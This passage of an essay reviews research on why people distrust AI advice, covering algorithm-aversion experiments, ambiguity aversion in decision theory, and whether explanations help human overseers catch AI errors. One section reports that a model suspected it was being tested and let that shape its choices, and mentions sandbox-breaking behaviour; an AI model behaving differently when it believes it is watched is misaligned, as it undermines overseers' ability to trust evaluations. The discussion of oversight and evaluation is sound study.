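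The sample was small for detecting modest effects. By a rough calculation from the published numbers, the charts could have done anything from lowering use by 10 percentage points to raising it by 18. An effect as large as that of adjustment looks unlikely, but one large enough to interest a company is possible. Bohlen and colleagues also didn't check whether participants had studied the charts.

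If the charts really had little effect, this counts against the idea that people reject models mainly because they can't see inside them. Ambiguity aversion predicts a small effect, because the charts added little to what people already knew about how often the model was right. But ambiguity aversion doesn't explain why about half of the people who couldn't adjust the model rejected it despite knowing its average error.

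The diagram of how an algorithm checks moles seemed to work better in the experiments by Cadario and colleagues, perhaps because those participants had no accuracy figure and only had to say what they would do.

### Overruling the algorithm they understood

Employees of a fashion company relied less on an algorithm they could understand than on one they could not. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied the company's allocators, who decided how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's article for the business school MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

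For half of the decisions, allocators received a recommendation from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received one from a hard-to-interpret machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus data on promotions and holidays. When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it, although the two algorithms performed similarly.

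To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They propose two mechanisms.

The first is *overconfident troubleshooting*. Suppose the formula recommends sending two handbags to a shop after three slow weeks. The allocator can see where the number comes from, remembers that it snowed, decides that sales will recover and sends five. Allocators often overruled the formula because of stories like this about its inputs, whereas the opaque model showed them no reasoning to dispute. Some of the stories may have been true, but on the whole overruling the formula led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

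The second is *social proofing*, in which respected colleagues vouch for an algorithm by helping to develop and test it. Allocators knew that their peers had done this for the opaque model. From this, an allocator learns something about how well the model works but almost nothing about how it works. She might raise her estimate of the model's accuracy or become surer of the estimate she already had, and only the second would reduce ambiguity. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that allocators were trying to reduce their uncertainty, which fits the ambiguity explanation, but interviews can't show which effect the vouching had.

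The experiment also can't isolate the effect of opacity. Peers supported the opaque model, and it used more data. An allocator who knew that the formula ignored holidays also had a decent reason to overrule it in December. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the difference to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators couldn't interrogate. A cleaner test would have peers vouch for both algorithms or for neither.

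Knowing what an algorithm takes into account can make people better at overriding it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, telling people which features an algorithm used cut the error in their demand forecasts by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. So it isn't always a failure when people accept an algorithm's advice less often, though it seems to have been at Tapestry.

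### Learning how an AI orders bread

An online experiment removed the influence of peers. Participants in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order without knowing the demand. In 30 of the rounds, most participants chose between their own order and an AI's. They earned more if the shop made more profit. They all used the same AI but learned different things about it.

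| What participants learned about the AI | Followed its recommendation | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A general description | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its running profit beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who learned both why and how followed the AI significantly less than those who got only a general description. People who learned only how also followed it less, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.074). Altintas and colleagues think that seeing the calculation made people believe they could do better themselves. That belief was usually wrong, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI would have.

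People's reported trust in the AI did not match how often they followed it. Those who learned both why and how reported slightly more trust than the group with the general description, but followed the AI least. People whose demand varied a lot trusted the AI less than people whose demand was steady, but followed it more often (48% against 38%).

Showing the running profit is closer to disclosing accuracy. It clearly raised trust but raised use by only 3 percentage points, which wasn't significant. Altintas and colleagues also recruited this group four months after the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. The effect on use may have been small because following the AI would have raised profits by only about 3% when demand was steady. Better information about results seems to have had more effect at the fashion retailer Zara. IESE, a business school, reports that managers who had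 most often overridden a pricing tool followed it more after the company gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned.

The results on process seem to contradict the skin cancer experiments. The competence hypothesis, which says that people like to bet on what they feel they understand, could reconcile them. An explanation of the algorithm makes it more attractive when the alternative is a dermatologist, but can make people feel competent to do the job themselves when the alternative is their own judgement. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has tested it by giving the same explanation to people with different alternatives.

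### Giving reasons for a particular recommendation

The charts and calculations described a whole system, whereas chatbots more often explain a single answer. Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that such explanations increase use slightly or not at all.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investments. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommended by an AI, and could revise their own. Half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Part of participants' pay depended on how their choices performed in a simulation.

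The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. A value of 0 would mean that the advice had no effect, and 1 that everyone followed it fully. The value was 0.32 without the explanation and 0.41 with it. This increase wasn't statistically significant, and by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.2.

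*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a clearer gain. With explanations, people followed 74.6% of correct AI advice, up from 69.9%, and how often they corrected wrong advice did not change significantly. This is the best sign among these experiments that explaining an AI's output makes people use it more. But an explanation can contain evidence that the answer is right, so people may have followed the advice because the argument convinced them, rather than because the explanation eased a dislike of opaque advisers.

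The table sets out what each disclosure did to use, and which explanation of distrust the result favours.

| Study | What people learned | What happened to use | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues | Exact success rates, 70% for the algorithm and 60% for humans | 39% still chose the humans, and more did when the consequences were serious | Objection to machines deciding |
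| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* | The model's average error | 32% and 47% chose a fixed model; 68% to 76% chose one they could modify | Wish for control |
| Bohlen and colleagues | The model's full logic, with its average error known to all | 64% with the charts, 60% without (not significant) | Wish for control; weak evidence against unknown process |
| DeStefano and colleagues | A formula they could follow, or an opaque model that peers had tested | They accepted the opaque model more often | Confidence in one's own judgement; beliefs about accuracy |
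| Altintas and colleagues | How and why the AI makes its recommendations | Fell from 45% to 36% | Confidence in one's own judgement |
| Altintas and colleagues | The AI's running profit | 48%, against 45% (not significant) | None clearly |
| IESE | Clearer feedback on revenue | Rose among managers who had overridden the tool most | Beliefs about accuracy |
| Choi and colleagues | A short reason for the recommendation | 0.41 of the difference in advice, against 0.32 (not significant) | None clearly |
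| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Explanations of the AI's advice | Following of correct advice rose from 70% to 75% | Unknown process, or persuasive arguments |

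## Whether caution about an unknown process is a mistake

Designers have good reason to reduce distrust of AI if the distrust is a mistake, but not if it protects people. Objections to letting machines decide are partly about values, so evidence alone can't show that they're mistaken. Caution about unknown odds is easier to assess, because decision theorists have long argued about whether it can be rational.

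### What it costs to dislike unknown odds

The case against ambiguity aversion starts from the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms about choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount when a particular event happens, the size of that amount should not affect which bet a person prefers.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) apply this to a single-urn version of Ellsberg's problem in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The last column of the table shows each bet's value under the maxmin rule.

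| Bet | Pays on black | Pays on red | Pays on yellow | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $10 | $0 | $0 | $3.33 |
| Red | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 | $6.67 |

People who dislike unknown odds prefer "black" to "red", because they know that 40 balls are black. They also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", because they know that 80 balls are red or yellow. But the two bets in each pair pay the same amount on yellow, $0 in the first pair and $10 in the second. Changing that shared payment shouldn't reverse the preference between black and red, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle.

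Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this can cost money when people learn something partway through. Suppose a woman who follows maxmin can either take "black or yellow" for free or pay $1 to find out whether the ball is yellow and then, if it isn't, choose between black and red. She pays, planning to choose red, because "red or yellow" is worth $6.67 to her. But once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the worst case for red is that the urn has no red balls, so red is worth nothing to her and black is worth $3.33. She switches to black, so she has paid $1 for the bet she could have had for free.

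If she foresees this, she would pay up to $3.33 not to find out whether the ball is yellow, because that is the difference between what the two bets are worth to her.

She could resolve to stick to her plan, but then her choices would depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays $10 on yellow before she bets on black or red. If the ticket costs $3, she buys it and plans to bet on red, because the ticket and the bet together cover 80 balls. If it costs $4, she doesn't buy it and bets on black. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the ticket is worthless and she faces the same choice in both cases, yet she bets on red if she bought the ticket and on black if she didn't.

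Something similar could happen with an AI. Suppose a disease has two equally common forms, and a patient knows that an AI treats 80% of all cases correctly, but not how accurate it is for each form. It could be right 60% of the time for one and 100% for the other, and she doesn't know which is which. Before she learns which form she has, she prefers the AI to a doctor who is right 75% of the time for both. Once she learns it, the AI's accuracy for her could be anything from 60% to 100%, so under maxmin she switches to the doctor. She would switch whichever form she had, so she might refuse a free test that would identify it.

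Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if hearing it analysed, with no new facts, wouldn't make the person regret it. They think people who refuse free information, or pay for a bet they could have had for nothing, would be embarrassed once somebody explained what they had done.

### When the evidence doesn't support one number

The patient could reply that she has no evidence for any particular figure for her form of the disease. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend this kind of reply in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, arguing that it can be more rational to admit ignorance than to make up a number and act on it. Anyone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms acts as if they had given every event a single probability, even events they know nothing about.

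One of their examples is a health official deciding whether to give all newborns a vaccine that prevents some deaths but may cause others. Nobody knows the probability of death with or without it. The official could pick two probabilities and calculate the best decision, but would then have to defend an arbitrary choice to bereaved parents. Another is a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. If a 90% chance would justify war and a 20% chance wouldn't, the government can't reasonably choose 90% just to satisfy an axiom.

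Consistent beliefs aren't necessarily reasonable. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom of the standard theory and never change their mind, whatever the evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, accept that the theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

Gilboa and colleagues also think that the sure-thing principle has less force when one urn is known and the other unknown. To apply it, the bettor has to consider an event such as "the known urn gives black and the unknown one red, or the reverse". She draws from only one urn, so she'll never find out whether this happened. A patient who chooses between a doctor and an AI is often in the same position, because she sees how her choice turned out but not what would have happened otherwise.

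They don't claim that caution is perfectly rational. People who lack evidence can stick with a default, such as peace or standard medical practice, or prepare for the worst case. Both approaches have drawbacks, and in some situations every choice may have them.

I find this defence persuasive when there is little evidence, but it weakens as results accumulate.

If an AI was right in 16 of 20 cases like the patient's, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%, so she has some reason to hesitate to choose it over a doctor who is right 75% of the time. If it was right in 800 of 1,000 such cases, the range is about 77% to 82%, which is entirely above the doctor's 75%, so the evidence no longer leaves open which is better. The vaccine example is also a reason not to choose caution automatically, since babies may die if the official does nothing.

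### Betting when nobody knows the odds

Ellsberg's experiment differs from the vaccine decision because someone may know what is in the urn. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, suggests that people avoid the unknown urn because they don't like betting against someone who knows more. That dislike is sensible in everyday life. Someone selling you a used car, for example, probably knows more about its faults than you do.

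Chen tested this by having participants set the odds for one another. In Zurich, 418 people each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. Participants could bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, or on which symbol most of the other participants had picked. Neither they nor the experimenter knew the odds for the symbols. In 14 of the 16 sessions, participants bet on the symbols more often than on the coin.

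Participants weren't rewarded for these choices, so Chen ran five more sessions in which a winning bet paid €4. This time the computer filled a virtual urn with the symbols the other participants had picked and drew one at random. People again preferred the unknown odds.

This doesn't prove they weren't averse to ambiguity. They tended to bet on the symbol they had picked, perhaps because they assumed others thought as they did. Suppose a participant believes that between 45% and 75% of the others picked the same symbol. Even if she gives the worst case a weight of α = 0.8, the bet is worth 0.75 − 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.51 to her, slightly more than the coin's 0.50. Chen acknowledges that such optimism could outweigh a small aversion.

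Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether unequal information matters. Chen cites one by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which fellow participants filled the urn and participants showed no ambiguity aversion. In another, by Oechssler and Roomets, balls fell through a board of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing its purpose, and most people still avoided the unknown odds. Li, Fairley and Fenneman compared several ways of filling an urn and found no significant difference between them. So fear of being less informed probably explains some ambiguity aversion, but it's hard to say how much.

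### Avoiding ambiguity that can only help

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested whether people avoid unknown odds even when they have nothing to fear from them. Participants valued bets on drawing two balls from an urn, putting the first back before drawing the second. They won $3 if the colours matched. If a share p of the balls is red and the rest are blue, the chance of winning is

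p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)²

An urn with equal numbers of red and blue gives a 50% chance of winning, and any other mix gives a better chance, such as 52% with 60 red and 40 blue. So even in the worst case, an urn with an unknown mix is as good as the 50–50 urn. Someone who understands this won't prefer the 50–50 urn, whatever their value of α.

Yet 45% of the 708 Americans in the sample valued two draws from the 50–50 urn more highly than two from the unknown urn, and 55% valued a simple bet on the colour of one ball from the 50–50 urn more highly than the two unknown draws. On average, people valued the simple bet at $1.18, two draws from the 50–50 urn at $1.10 and two from the unknown urn at $1.01. About half of the 17-cent gap between the simple bet and the unknown urn therefore appeared when the bet went from one ball to two, with no ambiguity involved.

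Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity in itself, and that misunderstanding isn't the main reason they undervalue the unknown urn. They asked 179 of the participants to value urns with between 40 and 60, 60 and 100, or 95 and 100 red balls out of 100. The average values were $0.99, $1.32 and $2.08, so most people seemed to realise that uneven urns are better. This group still undervalued the unknown urn as much as everyone else did. But half of them had valued it before they saw these examples, so this is a weak test of whether the examples helped.

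People may also have thought the mix could change between draws, in which case the unknown urn could be worse. They valued two draws from one unknown urn about the same as one draw from each of two separate unknown urns, where nothing guarantees a 50% chance. Jabarian and Lazarus accept they can't rule out this explanation.

Complexity seems to be a large part of the explanation. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) report, in an earlier version of the paper, that 158 participants also valued a bet on an urn whose mix was set by a lottery with known odds. This bet had an unambiguous 50% chance of winning, but working that out took two steps. The more people disliked it, the more they disliked the unknown two-ball urn, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation may be inflated because both dislikes were measured against the same simple bet, but an experiment by Halevy found a similar link. Al-Najjar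 and Weinstein report that 96% of the people in it who handled two-step odds correctly were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who didn't were averse to it.

Explanation seems to help with some of these choices. In a related experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, which Jabarian and Lazarus cite, people who had watched explanatory videos were less likely to choose an option that was certain to be worse. But in an older study that Chen cites, 80% of people still made Ellsberg's choices after hearing the argument against them. By Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, avoiding the two-ball urn therefore looks more like a mistake than avoiding Ellsberg's urn.

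### When the developer knows more than the user

An AI's developer usually knows more about it than its users do, so the AI is more like the used car than Chen's urn. This can give users a reason to be cautious even if they don't mind ambiguity.

Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be right 65% or 95% of the time. Her average estimate is 80%, so she prefers the AI to an expert who is right 75% of the time. She then learns that the developer tested the system and published nothing. If half of the developers with a 95% system would have published the result, and none with a 65% system would have, the silence lowers her estimate to 75%, the same as the expert's accuracy. If more than half would have published, she should choose the expert. That choice could look like ambiguity aversion, but it follows from what the silence implies about the AI's accuracy.

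Outside experts, too, can know less than the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could contribute to AI research. It relied on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR had much more internal information for a separate assessment it published the same month.

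### When a test record may not carry over

Even a developer who publishes everything about a system may not know how it will behave in new conditions. A diagnostic AI could be right 90% of the time at the hospitals that tested it and less often at one with older scanners.

A further problem is that some AI models can suspect they are being tested. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether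 suspecting a test makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tests, a rate of 1%, and suspects it is being tested in 400 of them. If all 10 failures happened in the other 600 tests, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 1.7%. If all 10 happened in the 400, that rate is zero. Someone who doesn't know how the failures were split can only place that rate between 0% and 1.7%, before allowing for chance or for other differences between tests and real use.

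Developers also become more cautious when they are less sure that their tests are reliable. Anthropic, in its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Which caution designers should remove

Suppose a patient knows that an AI is right between 75% and 95% of the time in cases like hers, and that her doctor is right 75% of the time. If she chooses the doctor only because the AI's figure is vague, she is making the same mistake as the people who avoided the two-ball urn. A designer should try to correct this mistake, probably by simplifying the comparison. Telling her that the AI is "at least as accurate as your doctor" may work better than giving her a range.

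If she is cautious because the developer hasn't published its results, the designer shouldn't try to talk her out of it. A diagram that made her feel she understood the system would remove caution she has good reason to keep. Publishing the results and letting outsiders check them would address the reason for her caution, and if the results are bad, she should become more cautious.

Resolving doubts about whether a record carries over requires results from real use, broken down by the conditions that matter. If accuracy were reported separately for the two forms of the disease, for instance, the patient would have no reason to avoid finding out which one she has. Until somebody collects such results, she can reasonably stay with a doctor whose record in cases like hers is better known.

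## Whether explanations would help people oversee AI

Someone who oversees an AI, such as a doctor who signs off on its diagnoses, has to accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Trusting it more may not help her do this.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and its overseer follows 70% of its outputs, right and wrong alike. She lets through 14 of its 20 errors. If explanations lead her to follow 90% of all outputs, right and wrong alike, she lets through 18. Explanations could instead help her calibrate her reliance by telling right outputs from wrong ones. If she then follows 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, she lets through only 6 errors.

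The table adds the mistakes she makes by overruling right outputs. It assumes yes-or-no decisions, so overruling a wrong output always corrects it.

| What the overseer follows | AI errors she lets through | Right outputs she overrules | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all outputs | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 90% of all outputs | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 90% of right outputs, 30% of wrong ones | 6 | 8 | 14 |
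| Everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Following more outputs, whether right or wrong, reduces total mistakes here from 38 to 26. But an overseer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones would do best to follow all of them, which would make her oversight pointless. She improves on the AI only if she overrules more wrong outputs than right ones.

Addressing ambiguity aversion alone should make her follow more of the AI's outputs, both right and wrong. If she stops minding unknown odds, or learns how often the AI is right, she will be more willing to rely on it, but she still won't know which 20 outputs are wrong. She might even catch fewer errors than the example suggests. If most of the AI's errors are in unusual cases, where its odds of being right are also vaguest, her aversion would have made her hesitate in those cases.

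Removing insensitivity could help more. Suppose someone knows she is right 70% of the time, and her best guess is that an AI is right 90% of the time in clear cases and 60% in unclear ones. With an insensitivity of 0.6 and no aversion, she treats the AI as if it were right 66% and 54% of the time, so she relies on her own judgment in both kinds of case. If she responded fully to her own beliefs, she would follow the AI only in the clear cases. But explanations would still have to give her accurate beliefs about which cases are clear.

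### Language models that explain their answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working on a problem), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

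| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. The full trace made people accept more right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones, so they told the two apart as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. With 25 people in each group, a 7-point difference in any of these acceptance rates could easily be due to chance. So it's also uncertain whether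 arguments on both sides help people reject wrong answers. People who saw both sides still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

The experiment gives more evidence about whether people felt they understood the AI. They found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses), although a different model wrote it afterwards. They found the trace, which the AI produced while working, the least helpful (57%). They accepted the answer more often when they found the trace helpful than when they didn't (87% compared with 36%), but judged it correctly less often (56% compared with 67%). Perhaps a muddled trace helps people notice that an answer may be wrong.

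A larger experiment found that explanations increased reliance on AI without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but no style significantly changed their accuracy. When the researchers later separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones.

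Researchers had seen this pattern before people used language models for such tasks. As Palod and colleagues recount, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it was right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people the workings of simple models that predicted apartment prices. This helped people predict a model's output when it had few inputs, but it also made them worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

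### Medical students who gave up the right diagnosis

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested explanations of AI advice on 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 real cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses for each. Students then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was right about 73% of the time, and could revise their percentages. More accurate answers earned them more money and led to larger donations to patients. About half of the students also saw an explanation that cited the patient's symptoms and test results.

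The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| Situation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations helped by 6.3 points when the AI was right and hurt by 4.9 when it was wrong, though the paper's abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6. Because the AI was usually right, the average gain was about 3 points. If these effects were the same for other systems, explanations would help on average whenever an AI was right more than about 44% of the time. That threshold weights gains and losses equally. If losses from bad advice matter three times as much, it rises to about 70%.

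The last row of the table is the most worrying for oversight, because these students could have stopped the error. Before the advice, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 80%. The wrong advice cut this to 36% on its own and to 21% with an explanation.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's revision. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a 50% chance and the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, she should move to about 92% by Bayes' rule. If she moves to 97%, she is treating the AI as if it were right 89% of the time.

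On average, students who saw no explanation treated the AI as 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. These students already relied on the AI too much, so there was no distrust for explanations to reduce. The explanations raised their reliance by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong, much as in the example where the overseer follows 90% of all the AI's decisions.

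Experience may protect people from this. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study led by Orson Xu in which lay people and primary care clinicians used AI to diagnose skin disease. The AI made lay people more accurate, but mostly because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Clinicians were more likely to catch the AI's errors and did best when they saw only its prediction.

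However, some of the difference between the two groups could come from their tasks. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed the diseases that might explain a picture.

Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis, and suggested asking users to commit to a diagnosis first. That may help, but the students in Khanna and colleagues' study wrote down their own probabilities first, and many still abandoned a correct diagnosis.

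### Reasons that people can check

Explanations helped much more in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that got six right and four wrong.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Questions answered correctly |
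|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs to do. They were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best one failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

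The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. People who saw a language model's explanation followed 84% of right answers but corrected only 16% of wrong ones. They were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer.

A plausible reason is that readers can check an argument about a short text by rereading the text to see whether the conclusion follows. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check, and most medical students can't quickly verify that a set of symptoms rules out the other four diagnoses. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

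Work by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Palod and colleagues summarise, fits this account. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources and inconsistencies give people something to check, but people may not use them. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), few people, while doing their tasks, open the sources an AI links to.

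If this is right, an explanation helps people oversee AI by exposing a mistake in a particular answer, which has little to do with making an unknown process feel familiar. The one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested were good at giving people a feeling of understanding, but people who saw them accepted 58% of wrong answers.

### Whether people who dislike ambiguity respond differently

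If ambiguity aversion is behind distrust, explanations that reduce ambiguity should affect people more the more they dislike it. Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, came close to testing this with 248 online workers. The workers first chose between a sure 25 cents and lotteries with known or partly hidden odds. The researchers fitted each person's choices to the formula

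value of a lottery = (p − βA/2) × vʳ

Here p is the chance of winning, A is the share of the odds that is hidden, v is the prize, and r measures the person's attitude to risk. A positive β means ambiguity aversion. If half of a lottery's odds are hidden, someone with β = 0.4 treats a 50% chance of winning like a 40% chance.

The workers then judged whether 50 film reviews were positive or negative. One group saw only the reviews. A second group also saw three influential words highlighted and the prediction of an AI that was right for 80% of the reviews. A third group saw all of this plus the AI's confidence.

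The extra information made workers agree with the AI more when it was wrong, but had no significant effect when the AI was right. Ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-tolerant workers did not differ significantly in how they responded. Attitude to risk mattered more, and risk-averse workers moved further towards the AI's predictions.

This is weak evidence against the ambiguity explanation. Of the 124 ambiguity-averse workers, 103 were also risk-averse, which makes the two attitudes hard to separate. Nobody saw the prediction without the highlighted words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explaining it. Three highlighted words also give people little information about how often an AI is right, so ambiguity aversion in the strict sense gives no strong reason to expect an effect. A better test would give some people a precise accuracy figure and check whether the ambiguity-averse respond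 most, as Nguyen's trial is due to do.

### Deferring to a robot that guessed

People sometimes defer to a machine without knowing how it reaches its decisions or how accurate it is. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people controlled a simulated drone. They saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

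When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. A rough calculation from these averages suggests they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. So they had some ability to tell when they had made a mistake, but because they were usually right to begin with, they reversed more right answers than wrong ones.

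A general dislike of machines whose odds of being right are unknown should have made people keep their own answers. But their own odds were vague too, since they had seen each picture for only about two thirds of a second, and their confidence averaged 55 out of 100. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident (49) than those who kept theirs (66). People who thought the robot was more intelligent also reversed more often, which suggests that beliefs about its accuracy mattered.

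No lives depended on these choices, and participants received no training, so the result may not carry over to military staff. But the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously.

### What to give an overseer

Each account of distrust calls for a different kind of information. The table also shows whether that information could help an overseer decide which outputs to overrule.

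| Information | Account that recommends it | Could it help her spot wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for an output | Unknown process | Yes, if she can check them |
| Overall error rate | Ambiguity aversion; mistaken beliefs about accuracy | No |
| Confidence for each case | Ambiguity aversion, when she doubts that the overall rate applies | Yes, if the figures are accurate |
| Feedback on outcomes | Mistaken beliefs about errors | Yes, if errors follow a pattern |
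| Assurance from outside assessors | Suspicion that the developer is hiding something; ambiguity aversion | Only if it covers where the system fails |

If people object to machines making decisions, that is a reason to leave the decision to a person rather than to adopt any of these measures. An overseer who follows nearly all of the AI's recommendations is making the decision in name only.

An overall error rate helps an organisation choose a system, but it doesn't help an overseer tell which outputs are wrong. If she is right 70% of the time and knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, she has reason to follow it always, and she then catches none of its errors. People may not follow a more accurate AI even when they know how accurate it is. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. They solved 37%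 of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing its answers, so they would probably have done much better by copying it. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

**Confidence for each case** could help more. Suppose the AI in the 100-case example is 95% confident in 60 cases and 57.5% confident in the other 40, and these figures are accurate. An overseer who is right 70% of the time follows the AI in the 60 cases and judges the other 40 herself. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she misses about 8 of its 20 errors and makes about 15 mistakes in total, compared with 20 if she always followed the AI.

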